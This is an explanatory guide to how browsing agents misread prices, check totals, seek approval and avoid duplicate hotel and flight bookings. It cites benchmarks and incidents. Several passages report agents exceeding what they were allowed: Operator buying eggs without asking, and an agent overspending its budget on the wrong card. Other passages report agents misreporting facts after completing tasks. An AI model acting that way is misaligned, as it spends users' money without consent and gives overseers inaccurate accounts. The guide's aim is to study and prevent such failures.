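*When Web Agents Fail* (Tinyfishie), a guide from the agent company TinyFish, describes runs that end with the status COMPLETED although the price field is empty. One possible cause is that the agent read the page before the final price had loaded. The guide recommends telling the agent to return `null` for anything it can't find, so that it doesn't substitute a label or a related value. This helps only if the next program checks for `null` before doing any arithmetic. The guide's sample check also treats a genuine price of 0 as missing, because it rejects any value that Python regards as false.

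Agents that write Python, as Browser Use's now do, get some protection, because Python raises an error when code converts empty text to a number. But writing `price or 0` removes that protection by replacing the empty text with 0, and any code that runs inside the page is JavaScript, which can convert empty text to 0 without an error. A model that adds up the prices itself doesn't convert empty text, but it can leave out a line item.

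There seems to be no published case of a browsing agent zeroing a line item in a booking, and nobody has measured how often it happens. The steps above follow from the rules of JavaScript, so they show only that the error is possible.

Booking software has made a similar mistake. In a thread David started on the website of Drupal, a system for building websites, people setting up booking sites report that a module called Rooms put the wrong price in the shopping cart. The cart showed $1.00, the price of a placeholder product, until the customer refreshed the page. Another site builder, dorys, had set the placeholder to $0.00 on a client's site, and the live cart showed that price even after repeated refreshes. An agent could read such a cart correctly and still get the wrong total.

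### Commas and points in prices

A script can also misread a loaded price as a much smaller number. According to MDN's *parseFloat()*, this function reads a number from the start of the text, stops at the first character it can't use and ignores the rest. It can't use a comma, so it reads "1,234.50" as 1. The loss is smaller on sites that put a comma before the decimals. In Copes's example, "237,21" becomes 237.

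The two common functions fail on different texts. Every text in this table except the empty one represents a price of 540 or 1,260 euros.

| Text | `parseFloat` | `Number` |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | NaN | 0 |
| 540 € | 540 | NaN |
| €540 | NaN | NaN |
| 1,260.00 | 1 | NaN |
| 1 260,00 | 1 | NaN |
| 1.260,00 | 1.26 | NaN |
| 1.260 | 1.26 | 1.26 |

`Number` is stricter about text because it rejects anything with characters left over after the number. *Convert a String to a Number in JavaScript* says it is more lenient with blanks and `null`, the values a script gets when a price is missing. The article also mentions a conversion tool that raises an error for empty text.

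Misreading the thousands separator affects prices of 1,000 or more, where a spending limit matters most. Suppose the travellers stay in Lisbon for seven nights. The room costs €1,260, cleaning €60 and the city tax €56, for a total of €1,376. If the script reads "1,260.00" as 1, it calculates a total of €117 and approves a stay that costs almost twice the limit.

Deleting every comma works for "1,260.00" but turns "237,21" into 23,721. The code has to identify the site's number format before it converts any price, for example from another price on the page that includes cents. Euro prices have either two decimals or none, so a single separator followed by exactly three digits must mark thousands. This rule would fail for the Kuwaiti dinar, which has three decimals.

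### Why a spending limit misses these errors

Call the true costs *c*<sub>1</sub>, *c*<sub>2</sub> and so on, none of them negative, and their sum *T*. If the agent counts some of them as zero or reads them as smaller than they are, its own total *R* can't exceed *T*. With a spending limit *B*:

*R* ≤ *T*, so if *T* ≤ *B*, then *R* ≤ *B*.

An upper limit can catch a missed discount, because that makes *R* too high, but a missing charge makes *R* too low. The limit will therefore never reveal a missing charge if the travellers can afford the booking, and if they can't, the missing charge may hide that. For example, when the room is counted as €0, the Lisbon stay appears to be €616 under the limit instead of €76.

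Missing prices also distort comparisons between rooms. An agent looking for the cheapest room will favour one whose price failed to load, because it treats the missing price as zero.

The limit is still necessary. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists a case in which an agent running on Claude Opus 4.1 with a $1,000 budget charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method. A harness that blocks any payment above the budget would have prevented this, provided it had the correct amount.

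An agent can also complete a task but misreport details such as the price. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) studied simulated customer-service conversations for an airline and a shop. The benchmark it used counted a run as successful if it reached the required result, but 27% to 78% of the successful runs, depending on the model and setting, contained a violation such as a misreported fact or a broken policy. Only some of these violations involved prices, so the range doesn't measure how often agents misquote a price.

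### Correct figures, wrong total

An agent can also read every figure correctly but misunderstand what it covers. In the simplest case, it reports the €180 nightly rate as the price of the stay. The site can cause this error too. In the Rooms thread, Marvine found that the "total" on the review page was the price of one night until the page reloaded. If the agent instead takes a price that already covers three nights and multiplies it by three, it gets €1,620 for the room. That exceeds the limit, so the agent stops, and the travellers only lose an affordable room.

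The amount due today may be only a deposit. If the Lisbon stay required a 25% deposit, the payment page would show €156, and an agent that took the total from the amount next to the "Pay" button would report a quarter of the cost. Sites can also miscalculate deposits. Another user of Rooms, scadaddle, found that the module calculated the deposit as a percentage of the $1 placeholder, so a 25% deposit would be 25 cents.

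Travellers pay some charges outside the booking site. If the hotel collects the city tax on arrival, the site may charge €600 and mention the other €24 in a note. The travellers set their limit for the whole stay, so the agent should count the €24 towards it and report separately what they have paid and what they still owe.

The number of guests can also change the price. If the form has gone back to one guest, the city tax falls to €12 and the total to €612. The total is lower only because the booking is for one person.

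Currency errors are harder to notice because the digits don't change. If a pound is worth €1.15, a total of £624 is about €718, which is over the limit, but an agent that misreads it as €624 will think it is under. A dollar sign may mean American, Canadian or Australian dollars. Sites can also choose the currency based on the location of the agent's browser. In *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, working from Ontario, checked 330 online merchants for an imaginary buyer in New York. Thirty merchants showed one of the study's two programs prices in Canadian dollars or pounds. The agent should record the currency code with every amount and never add amounts in different currencies.

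Finally, the total may include extras that the travellers didn't request, such as insurance that the site selected by default. The Lisbon budget has €76 to spare, so insurance at €35 would raise the total to €659, which is still within the limit.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, tested six agents on 16 kinds of manipulative page, including pages with harmful default settings. The agents often failed to recognise the manipulation. Even when their written reasoning mentioned it, they tended to prioritise finishing the task. The models in that study are now old.

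More recent results are better. *SovereignPA-Bench* (Liu, 2026) ran 17 openly available models through 1,510 simulated bookings, each with one optional extra. If the agent's order didn't mention the extra, the form kept its current selection, as real checkout pages do. Granite-4.2-30B got the extra wrong in 14% of bookings, GLM-4.7-Flash in 10% and Gemma-4-31B in 0%. Ticking the extra in advance barely changed the overall success rate. But the agents had standing instructions to buy no unrequested extras and to name any extras in their reports. Many real users won't think to give such instructions, so a booking harness should include them by default.

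### What sellers have to display

Price-display laws affect which page an agent should read. In the United States, a Federal Trade Commission rule has covered live-event tickets and short-term lodging, such as hotels and holiday rentals, since 12 May 2025. It also applies to lodging sold through other companies' websites, but not to flights.

Under the rule, any price offered must be the total price, including every mandatory charge the seller can calculate in advance. In the staff guide's example, a resort with a nightly rate of $199 and a compulsory resort fee of $39 must give its price as $238 a night. A holiday rental must also include its cleaning fee. The seller may leave out taxes and other government charges, shipping and optional extras, but must add any that apply before asking for payment. The final amount must be at least as prominent as the earlier total.

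If the Lisbon stay were in the United States with the same prices in dollars, the first page could therefore show $600, but the page before payment would have to show $624. An agent that copied the first total would report $24 too little, even though the seller had followed the rule.

According to the European Union's *Pricing and payments*, sellers in the EU must tell customers the full price, including taxes and charges, before they pay. *Price transparency*, guidance from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), requires prices to include any taxes and fees that the customer can't avoid.

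In the EU, a pre-ticked box does not count as consent to an extra charge, and the customer is entitled to a refund, though this is of little use to travellers who don't know they bought insurance. In the US, FTC staff treat a charge that depends on a pre-ticked box as mandatory, so the seller has to include it in the total from the start. An agent that only checks whether the total rises between the first page and the last will then miss the extra.

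For an agent, these rules mean that the last page before payment is the best place to read the total. Earlier pages often don't contain enough information. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues tried to work out the full price at 330 merchants from the product and policy pages alone. With one of their two programs, they succeeded at 18. By their criteria, the price was undetermined at another 178, because of tax at 137 and shipping at 41. The proportion for hotels could be quite different, because nearly all the merchants were retailers, the programs never opened a cart or checkout, and a later audit contradicted many of the negative verdicts on prices and terms.

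The same study examined a few large travel companies in more detail, with one visit to each. A resort stated that its nightly rate included a mandatory charge but did not mention tax. A hotel disclosed a mandatory nightly fee for the site's default dates, but not for the dates the researchers wanted. An agent that checked the fees before entering the travellers' dates would have seen different information from one that checked afterwards.

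### A procedure for checking the total

The harness can run the following checks on the last page before payment:

1. Save each cost as the text on the page, with its currency and what it covers (a night, a person or the stay). If there is no text, record the cost as missing. Convert the text to a number afterwards, and raise an error if any of it doesn't fit the expected format.
2. Compare the costs with a list of expected lines, here the room, cleaning and city tax. If a line is missing, treat the total as unknown.
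3. Calculate the total from the travellers' request: 3 × €180 + €60 + 3 × 2 × €4 = €624.
4. Read the site's own total from the page and compare the two.
5. Check that both totals lie between a lower bound and the spending limit, here €540 and €700.
6. If anything is missing or disagrees, don't press "Reserve".

The lower bound, or floor, is the lowest advertised rate multiplied by the number of nights. This is how the limit, the floor and the comparison of totals deal with the errors described above:

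| Error | Agent's total | Site's total | €700 limit | €540 floor | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room counted as zero | €84 | €624 | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| One night's rate used for the stay | €264 | €624 | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Cleaning fee left out | €564 | €624 | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Insurance ticked in advance | €624 | €659 | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Form set to one guest | €624 | €612 | Missed | Missed | Caught |
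| City tax due at the hotel, left out of both | €600 | €600 | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Pounds read as euros | 624 | 624 | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The agent detects the missing city tax by checking the list of expected lines, and it detects that the price is in pounds by recording the currency. It detects the wrong guest count only because it calculated the tax for the two people in the request. If it had used the number of guests on the form, both totals would have been €612.

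**Missing and zero costs.** A cost can really be zero, as when the hotel waives the cleaning fee or a child stays free. The text "€0.00" or "free" shows that the cost is zero and a blank does not, but both may become 0 when converted to numbers, so the harness has to record a missing cost before it converts anything. It also helps to distinguish a page that the agent couldn't read from one that it read in full without finding the amount, as de Valois-Franklin and colleagues do. Reloading the page may solve the first problem but probably not the second.

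There is some evidence that agents cope better with an obviously missing value than with a wrong one. *RITE* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) replayed recorded e-commerce tasks to ten models, giving each model the correct value, a plausible but wrong one, or an error message at a chosen point. The wrong value roughly halved the success rate compared with the correct one, and did more harm than the error message. A room price of zero is less plausible than the wrong values in that study, so models may notice it more often. Adding a checker made the models question values and fetch them again more often, but improved the final results only a little. A harness should therefore block the booking when a price is missing, not just warn the model.

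A long booking spreads its costs over several pages, and the software running the agent often deletes old page text to save space, so the agent can lose track of a fee it read earlier. *Less Context, Better Agents* (2026) describes agents that had to enter hotel receipts in an expense form line by line. One agent tried to add a $25 resort fee, but the form rejected its name for the category. The error message listed the correct name, "Hotel-ResortFee". The agent tried another wrong name and then submitted the form without the fee, so the lines added up to $25 less than the receipt. Agents in the study were less likely to stop before entering every line when they had a short running summary of completed steps.

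The list of costs can also be wrong, because some sites include the cleaning fee or tax in the room rate and don't show it separately. The harness should mark such a cost as included, not missing. Otherwise, the agent may stop needlessly or count it twice.

Recalculating the total from a bad reading repeats the error. If the code has read the rate as 0, it will get €84 every time. The code must therefore read the site's total directly from where it appears on the page. It should take the rate for the floor from a separate reading, such as the earlier list of search results, because a floor based on the bad reading would also be zero.

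Hotels may charge different rates for different nights. If Friday and Saturday cost €200 each and Sunday costs €140, the three nights cost €540, but an agent that multiplies Friday's rate by three gets €600. The agent should add up the nightly rates where the site lists them.

Rounding can cause small differences, so the comparison should allow a gap of a few cents, but not much more. In another receipt from *Less Context, Better Agents*, the agent entered $480 for the room, $72.05 for tax and $28 for parking. These add up to $580.05, but the receipt total was $580.42. Rounding three amounts to the nearest cent can't produce a 37-cent gap, so at least one figure was wrong.

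An agent that stops whenever the total is below a set floor will catch the $1 placeholder in the Rooms module, which a test for zero alone would miss. An advertised "from" price can serve as the floor because it is normally the lowest rate. At one company, de Valois-Franklin and colleagues found a starting price below every price on offer for their dates. An agent that reported that price as the cost would be wrong, but the price still works as a floor. A genuine discount could bring the total below the floor and make the agent stop unnecessarily, but the travellers can then tell it to continue.

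When the site's total differs from the one the agent expected, the site's may be wrong. In *Booking request overview price mismatch*, the owner of a booking site reports that the price in the overview sometimes differed from the listed price and became correct after a few refreshes. The software's support staff couldn't reproduce the fault. An agent that finds such a mismatch can reload the page, check that its entries are still there and read everything again. If the totals then agree, it can continue. If they don't, it should show the travellers both figures and the missing or unexplained amount. It shouldn't keep reloading until a total matches, because that would defeat the check.

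An agent can sometimes make a decision without knowing the exact cost. If the Lisbon site shows €600 before tax and a maximum tax of €50, the total is at most €650, and the agent can confirm that the stay is within the budget. An agent can also reject a booking without knowing the total if the terms are unsuitable. At the resort in the study by de Valois-Franklin and colleagues, the tax was missing, but the cancellation terms already ruled out the booking.

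## Reviewing and committing the booking

The Lisbon form is complete, and the total of €624 is within the €700 limit. Pressing "Reserve" creates the booking, so the agent should first read the final summary page afresh and compare it with the travellers' original request.

### The final comparison

The agent should compare the summary page with the travellers' original request rather than with its own notes, which may contain the same mistake. If it misread "the 5th of March" as 3 May, its plan, the form and the summary page will all show 3 May. The harness should therefore save the travellers' exact words at the start and give them to the model again at the end.

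For the hotel, the agent should compare these details:

| Detail | Request | What the comparison can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Lisbon, Portugal | A hotel in Lisbon, Ohio, or another branch of the same chain |
| Dates | Friday 5 to Monday 8 March 2027 | A swapped or shifted date |
| Guests | Two adults | A form that has gone back to one guest |
| Total | At most €700 | A missing fee or an unrequested extra |
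| Currency | Euros | A price in pounds |
| Cancellation | Not mentioned | A rate with no refund |

For a flight, the review should also cover the airports, the passengers' names and whether the ticket is one-way or round trip. *ReUseIt* (Liu, Sra and colleagues, 2026) shows an agent that selected "round trip" on Google Flights when the user had asked for a one-way ticket. On Booking.com, an agent that needed to add adults pressed the "+" beside the number of children.

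The travellers didn't mention cancellation, so the agent has nothing to compare the hotel's terms with. Hotels often sell the same room at two rates, with no refund on the cheaper one. An agent that looks only for the lowest price will choose the non-refundable rate. The agent should show the travellers both rates and ask which they want. It should also ask when any other detail differs from the request, even if the change looks like an improvement, such as a larger room for €20 more.

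Code can compare the dates, numbers and currency. A second model could judge the rest, but its approval alone is weak evidence. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether web tasks had succeeded, using the task description, the last three screenshots and the agent's answer. A person checked 45 of the verdicts and agreed with 78% of them. The person considered about 15% of the runs that GPT-4o passed to be failures. GPT-4o is now an old model, but that error rate would be far too high for payments.

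### What the travellers need to see

Before it commits, the agent sends the travellers a message asking for approval. A poor one might read:

> I found a double room in Lisbon for 5–8 March, and it's within your budget. Shall I book it?

A better message for the same room contains the details from the hotel's final page, with a screenshot of that page attached:

> I haven't booked anything yet. The hotel's final page shows:
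>
> - Double room in Lisbon, Portugal, for 2 adults
> - Arrival Friday 5 March 2027, departure Monday 8 March 2027 (3 nights)
> - Room €540, cleaning €60, city tax €24
> - Total €624, all due now (your limit is €700)
> - Free cancellation until 6 p.m. Lisbon time on 3 March, then no refund
>
> You didn't say whether you need to be able to cancel. Shall I book this room for €624?

If the calendar had stopped a month early and the model had missed this, the page would show 5–8 February, but the poor message would still give the dates as 5–8 March. The travellers would see that these matched their request and approve the wrong stay. They can't detect a misread page from a message that reports only what the agent believes, because a correct booking would produce the same message.

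A confirmation message written by the agent can still expose a misunderstood request. If the agent wrongly thinks the travellers want to arrive on 3 May, it will probably write 3 May, and they will notice. To expose a misread page as well, the harness has to use code to copy the details directly from the page into the message. The screenshot gives the travellers another way to check, but a date shown as 05/03/2027 needs a weekday beside it because it could mean 5 March or 3 May.

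### How well people spot an agent's mistakes

Liu and colleagues studied how people find errors in an agent's work. Six employees of a large company, all daily users of language models, each examined three web tasks that an agent had failed. They used a screen recording and a list of the agent's steps, then edited the list to help the agent succeed.

All six participants found problems, but they needed an average of about 15 minutes for the three tasks. They paused and replayed the recordings, and were often unsure why the agent had gone wrong. One participant couldn't tell whether the agent or the website was at fault when a search box didn't respond to a click. Another couldn't find the agent's chosen article anywhere on the page. Typical errors included failing to apply filters and only partly filling in forms, and both could easily produce a wrong booking.

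The participants then spent about as long again on their corrections. The corrected steps raised the agent's success rate by only about 5.4 percentage points over the same kind of plan without the edits. One participant said that doing the task by hand would have been faster than writing the instructions.

The study's participants knew that every run had failed. Travellers who receive an approval request don't know whether anything is wrong, and they are unlikely to spend five minutes looking. But a summary page is much shorter than a recording, and its errors may be easier to see. The study suggests that a recording of the whole session is a poor basis for approval. It had only six participants and no bookings to approve, so it can't show how many wrong bookings people would let through.

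Liu and colleagues built checks into the agent's instructions. Their system, ReUseIt, runs a task several times, collects the mistakes and turns them into conditions, such as that a field must show exactly the value the agent typed. If a condition fails, the agent retries the step up to three times, then tells the user where it got stuck and why. Average success on 15 web tasks rose from 24.2% to 70.1%. In a separate study with nine people, the checks also helped users understand what had gone wrong.

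This method would need two changes before it could be used for bookings. ReUseIt learns from five runs of the original task and five of each variation. All of these runs would have to stop before the commit step, or they could create real reservations. The automatic retries must also exclude the commit step, because a payment that appears to have failed may have gone through.

### When agents ask for approval

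According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT is designed to ask for confirmation in the chat before it confirms a booking, makes a payment, or takes other actions that could be hard to reverse or that create a financial or legal commitment. Users can allow it to open any website without asking, but that permission doesn't extend to the booking. OpenAI gives no figure for how reliably ChatGPT asks for confirmation.

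When Anthropic introduced its Chrome extension in August 2025, it said that Claude would ask users before making purchases or taking other high-risk actions. Google said in December 2025 that its agent in Chrome would ask before completing purchases or payments. Both statements are at least about a year old, so travellers should check how the current versions behave.

An agent can also fail to follow the rule. In February 2025, the *Washington Post* columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator, OpenAI's browser agent, to find cheap eggs for delivery. It bought a dozen for $31, including delivery charges and a tip, without asking first. OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards had fallen short. It has since replaced Operator with ChatGPT agent and then withdrawn that product, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, so the incident is weak evidence of how often current agents buy without asking.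 A harness can enforce the rule more firmly by blocking the final button until the user approves.

Booking details can change while the agent waits for approval. ChatGPT's cloud browser runs on a remote computer even after the user closes their own, and pauses when it needs an answer. The answer might come an hour later, after a ten-minute hold has expired. The harness should apply the approval only to the details in the message. Once the travellers reply, it should read the page again and press "Reserve" only if those details are unchanged. If the total has risen to €640, the agent should ask again, unless the travellers have already agreed to any total up to €700.

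Users can also ask ChatGPT for a link to take over the cloud browser. For an expensive or non-refundable booking, this is better than relying on a summary because the traveller can read the live page and submit the booking themselves.

### When the submission times out

After the agent presses "Reserve", the harness waits for a reply from the hotel's server. If none arrives within a set time, it reports a timeout. This doesn't establish whether the booking failed. In the following invented sequence, the connection drops after the server has created the booking:

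| Time | Agent | Hotel's server |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Presses "Reserve" | Receives the request |
| 4 seconds | Waits | Creates the first booking and charges €624 |
| 5 seconds | Waits | Sends a confirmation, which never arrives |
| 30 seconds | Reports a timeout | Has finished |
| 40 seconds | Presses "Reserve" again | Creates the second booking and charges €624 |

The second confirmation arrives normally, so the agent reports one successful booking for €624, but the travellers have paid twice, €1,248 in total. A €700 limit on each payment doesn't prevent this, because each payment is below it. The harness needs to apply the limit to the whole task and count the first payment as spent unless it confirms that the payment failed. Only €76 then remains, so the harness blocks the second attempt.

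The agent can also book rooms at two different hotels. If its first attempt took the last room, the second attempt fails because the hotel is full, so the agent books another hotel. A search for duplicates at the second hotel will not find the first reservation.

To prevent duplicate bookings, the harness should record each attempt before it submits the booking. The record should include the hotel, dates, guests and total, and remain if the agent crashes or the user starts a new run. After a timeout, the harness marks the result as unknown and blocks further attempts. The agent then looks for the booking in the travellers' account and email. If it finds a confirmation, it compares the details with the request and stops.

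Finding no record of the booking is weaker evidence. The server may still be processing it, the email may be late, and a guest who booked without an account may have no list of reservations. A pending charge on the card isn't conclusive either, since a bank can authorise a payment for a booking that later fails. If the agent still can't tell after a few minutes, it should ask the travellers to contact the hotel. They may lose the room while they wait, but a second non-refundable booking could be much more expensive.

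Some sites offer a one-time request key, often called an idempotency key, which makes it safe to try again. It works as follows:

1. Before the first attempt, the agent's software creates a unique code and sends it with the booking.
2. The server creates the booking and stores the result under that code.
3. If the reply gets lost, the software sends the same request with the same code.
4. The server finds the stored result and returns it without creating another booking.

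The software must use the same key for every retry of a booking and a new key for each new booking. If it creates a new key after the timeout, the server will treat the retry as a separate booking. The server also has to support the key, so an agent can't add this protection to an ordinary page by itself.

Some booking forms contain a similar code in a hidden field. Submitting the same form twice may then be safe, but reloading the page usually produces a new code and removes the protection. Other sites disable the button after one click, which stops an accidental double click from submitting the form twice but doesn't prevent a second attempt on a reloaded page. Since an agent usually can't tell which measure the site uses, checking for an existing booking before resubmitting is the safer default.

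### What travellers can undo

Whether travellers can reverse a mistaken booking depends mostly on its terms. A flexible hotel rate may allow free cancellation until a day or two before arrival, while a non-refundable rate may allow no refund even five minutes after payment. In the European Union, the general 14-day right to withdraw from an online purchase does not cover flights or hotel stays on specific dates.

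A US Department of Transportation rule covers flights to, from or within the United States that are booked at least seven days before departure. The airline must either let travellers cancel without penalty within 24 hours of booking or let them hold the quoted fare for 24 hours without paying. If the airline chooses to offer only the hold, an agent that pays immediately gives up this protection. The rule applies to airlines, so a booking through a travel agency depends on the agency's own terms.

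Suppose the travellers fly to Lisbon from the United States, and their agent books 3 May instead of 5 March. If the agent pays at 10 a.m. on 1 December and the airline offers free cancellation for 24 hours, they have until 10 a.m. on 2 December to notice the error and cancel. The agent should read the confirmation page and email immediately, since the stored booking may differ from the summary. Its report should give the booking reference and the exact cancellation deadline with its time zone.

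Cancelling a duplicate booking is risky because the two confirmations may have the same hotel, dates and names and differ only in their references. Cancelling both would leave the travellers without a room. The agent should first make sure that the booking it intends to keep is valid, then check the refund terms for the other. Since the cancellation may be impossible to reverse, the agent should ask for approval again before cancelling that booking by its reference.

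### Booking through an API or site tools

A company can let software make bookings without using the form at all. An API (application programming interface) accepts structured requests from other programs, and travel agencies have long used such interfaces to sell rooms and flights. WebMCP, a proposed web standard, lets a page offer similar functions to an agent that has it open. A hotel's tool might accept a request like this:

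```
book_room({
  check_in:  "2027-03-05",
  check_out: "2027-03-08",
  adults:    2,
  max_total: 700,
  currency:  "EUR",
  request_key: "7f3a-91c2"
})
```

The agent doesn't have to find a button, and the date can be read only one way. The tool could also make the server refuse the booking if the total exceeds €700 at the moment of purchase, even if the total was lower when the agent checked the page. All of this depends on what the hotel includes, as the following table shows.

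| Error | Effect of booking through a tool or API |
|---|---|
| The click lands on the wrong element | Can't happen, since there is no click |
| The site swaps the day and month | Prevented if the tool accepts only ISO dates |
| The agent misunderstands "next Friday" | Still possible |
| The total leaves out the city tax | Still possible |
| The price rises before the commit step | Prevented if the server checks a maximum total |
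| A retry creates a second booking | Prevented if the tool accepts a request key |

If the agent misreads 5 March as 3 May, it will send a valid request for 3 May. If the hotel's tool returns a price of 540 with no explanation, the agent may be unable to determine whether that includes cleaning and tax. The server can also change the date after accepting it, as one hotel plugin did. The agent should therefore still make the final comparison, using the details that the tool returns.

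The ChatGPT desktop app already supports WebMCP. According to OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app*, ChatGPT can use tools from a page open in the app's built-in browser, for example to compare travel options or update a shopping cart. Each tool works only on the page that provides it, and ChatGPT can't use tools that come only from embedded content. If a hotel embeds another company's booking form, the agent may therefore have to fill it in by clicking and typing.

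ChatGPT still asks for confirmation before making a purchase through a site tool, and instructions from the site can't replace the user's approval. OpenAI notes that a tool may do things the visible page does not offer. A traveller watching the screen might not see the action, so the approval message may be the only chance to catch a mistake.

### Airlines that refuse outside agents

Some companies don't want outside agents to book at all. In a statement of 11 November, *United Restricts Access for Third-Party AI Agents* (2026), United Airlines said it is restricting unauthorised AI assistants on its own platforms and through travel agencies and aggregators. Vasile (2026), in *United Bans AI Agents From Booking Flights For Customers*, called this the first such move by a US airline. American Airlines' terms in December 2025 mentioned AI tools and allowed the airline to deny access over a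 reservation that broke the terms, even if someone else had made it for the customer.

United gives three reasons. Sharing a login with an assistant can expose sensitive information. The assistant may make unintended purchases, change the account or spend the customer's miles. Automated actions could also break federal rules, which require a human to acknowledge at check-in that the bags contain no banned substances. Banks have similar concerns about logins. Smalley (2026) reports in *United to block customers from using AI agents, citing cyber threats* that Bank of America had warned customers the week before never to share their user IDs and passwords with agents.

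Schlappig (2026), in *United Airlines Bans "AI Agents," Claims It's To "Protect Customers"*, quotes a definition from United's contract that includes AI assistants and browsers even when the passenger supervises or approves what they do. A careful approval message therefore doesn't make an agent's booking acceptable to United. The definition also covers software that only searches for flights, but the ban itself concerns tickets and purchases, so it is unclear whether passengers may let an agent find a flight and then book it themselves.

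United can cancel reservations that break its ban on AI booking agents, according to *AI Booking Agents Banned by United Airlines* (Cross, 2026). Travellers could therefore lose their flight even if the agent booked the right one at the right price. An agent should check whether the airline accepts bookings made by AI agents before it starts.

The aviation analyst Henry Harteveldt gave commercial reasons for the ban in remarks reproduced in Slashdot's *United Airlines Bans AI Agents From Booking Flights On Behalf of Travelers* (2026). He argued that United doesn't want another powerful intermediary between it and its customers, or to pay for a surge of flight searches by bots. One reader of the site objected that travellers have always relied on agents and automated systems to make bookings. Another replied that people who handle money for others can be held accountable, but that it isn't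 yet legally settled who is responsible when an AI agent buys a much more expensive ticket.

The commercial motive doesn't make the safety reasons wrong. Unintended purchases are a real risk, although United's statement gives no examples or figures. The check-in argument is a weaker reason to ban bookings, because an agent could buy the ticket and leave the baggage declaration to the passenger. Agent developers have partly addressed the password problem. In ChatGPT's cloud browser, users type their passwords into a secure form that the model can't read. But the browser stays signed in until the session expires, so the agent can still use the account.

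Cross reports that Southwest built a plugin that lets ChatGPT users browse its flights and continue to its website, while Delta offers its own assistant for bookings and changes and has no partnership that lets outside agents book.

United may find some agents easier to block than others. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* explains that the cloud browser signs its requests, so a website can verify that they come from ChatGPT. Agents working in a customer's own browser may be much harder to distinguish from the customer. United also plans to publish advice on where to get help if an agent takes an unintended action. If a site blocks an agent, the agent should tell the traveller and stop, because a ticket obtained by getting round the block may be cancelled before the flight.

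## Testing whether an agent books reliably

A good test of a booking agent checks the room, nights, number of guests and price that the site has stored. Researchers can't read a real hotel's database or fill its rooms with fake reservations, so most published tests check something easier, such as the last page the agent reached. Scores therefore depend heavily on what each test counts as success.

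### BookingArena

*Scaling Web Agent Training through Automatic Data Generation and Fine-Grained Evaluation* (Logeswaran, Kim and colleagues at LG, 2026) describes BookingArena, a set of 120 booking tasks on 20 real websites, including Booking.com, Airbnb, Hilton and Google Flights. Each site has two easy, two medium and two hard tasks. The researchers split every task into constraints, which are single requirements such as the place or the arrival date. Easy tasks have 3.95 constraints on average, medium ones 5.45 and hard ones 7.30.

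An agent gets one score for the share of constraints it meets and another for the share of tasks it completes. A task counts as complete only if the agent meets every constraint. If a task has seven constraints and the agent gets only the arrival date wrong, it scores 6/7, or 86%, on constraints and zero on the task. The task score is more informative for travellers, because one wrong date can leave them without a booking on the day they arrive.

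| Agent | Constraints met | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Operator (March 2025 version) | 68.7% | 33.0% |
| LG's own model | 60.2% | 29.9% |
| UI-TARS | 53.6% | 26.7% |
| Claude computer use (October 2024 version) | 48.7% | 16.8% |
| Browser Use | 45.3% | 18.8% |

Operator met more than two thirds of the constraints but completed only a third of the tasks. According to Logeswaran and colleagues, it often chose a date one day off, such as 14 May instead of 15 May. They don't give a rate or say whether the cause was a neighbouring calendar cell, a time zone or something else. On Google Flights, Operator met 88.1% of the constraints but completed 40.0% of the tasks, which is consistent with tasks failing because of a single wrong detail.

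Wrong dates can't explain all of Operator's failures. If it had failed each constraint independently at its average rate, it would have completed only about 14% of the tasks. It completed 33.0%, so its errors must have clustered, with some runs meeting every constraint and others missing several.

The researchers' own agent got the location right 79% of the time, the start date 55%, the end date 47% and the number of guests 25%. They suggest that agents do better on details they fill in early. The guest counter also usually has a default value, so an agent that never reaches it leaves a plausible number in place.

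These figures are a poor guide to the agents of late 2026, because all the commercial versions date from 2024 or early 2025. With six tasks per site, one task changes a site's score by about 17 percentage points. Even over all 120 tasks, the margin of error on Operator's 33.0% is about eight points either way, so its lead over LG's model could be due to chance. Another model, GPT-4o, scored the agents using only the last screenshot and the page's address.

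### Newer agents

No leading developer appears to have published a late-2026 score for bookings on live sites. The closest evidence comes from more general tests, and scores for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 vary widely between them.

OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 scored 93.0% on Online-Mind2Web, a test of 300 tasks on popular sites, according to *Online-Mind2Web*, a leaderboard run by the browser company Steel. Browser Use's hosted agent was first with 97.0% when Steel last updated the ranking on 16 April 2026. Steel warns that OpenAI used a different judge, so the two scores aren't directly comparable. Awadallah and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 in their own harness and got 83.4% on the same tasks.

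*ClawBench* has 153 tasks on 144 live platforms and tests the final step of each without buying anything. A person first completes each task and identifies the request that would finalize it. When the agent sends that request, the software records its contents and blocks it before it reaches the site. A model then compares the agent's run and the blocked request with the person's.

| Test | Basis of the score | GPT-5.4 |
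|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web (OpenAI) | A model judges screenshots | 93.0% |
| Online-Mind2Web (Awadallah and colleagues) | A model judges the run | 83.4% |
| Imitation scheduling site (same researchers) | Database changes, or the answer if the task is a look-up | 76.0% |
| Imitation marketplace, "Stay" (same researchers) | The same | 75.0% |
| WebTailBench v1.5 (same researchers) | A model judges the final result | 57.4% |
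| *ClawBench* | A model judges the run and the blocked request | 6.5% |

The best model on *ClawBench*, Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 33.3% of the tasks. On the travel tasks, the best score was 30.8%, and GPT-5.4 scored 7.7%. Every travel score is a multiple of one thirteenth, so there seem to be only 13 travel tasks, too few to rank the models reliably. Many runs failed because a site blocked the agent, the model refused the task or the agent stopped before the last step, none of which produces a wrong booking.

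Awadallah and colleagues report that, of the GPT-5.4 runs on WebTailBench that had an error, 25.9% contained a wrong value or a broken constraint. In 19.2% of the runs with an error, the agent stated something that the evidence contradicted.

Newer models are better at operating computers. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a set of long computer tasks, against 70.2% for Claude Opus 5. But OpenAI used an offline version of the test, so it includes no live booking sites. The score also gives credit for partly finished tasks, much as BookingArena's constraint score does. GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task, though a hotel booking is a much shorter task.

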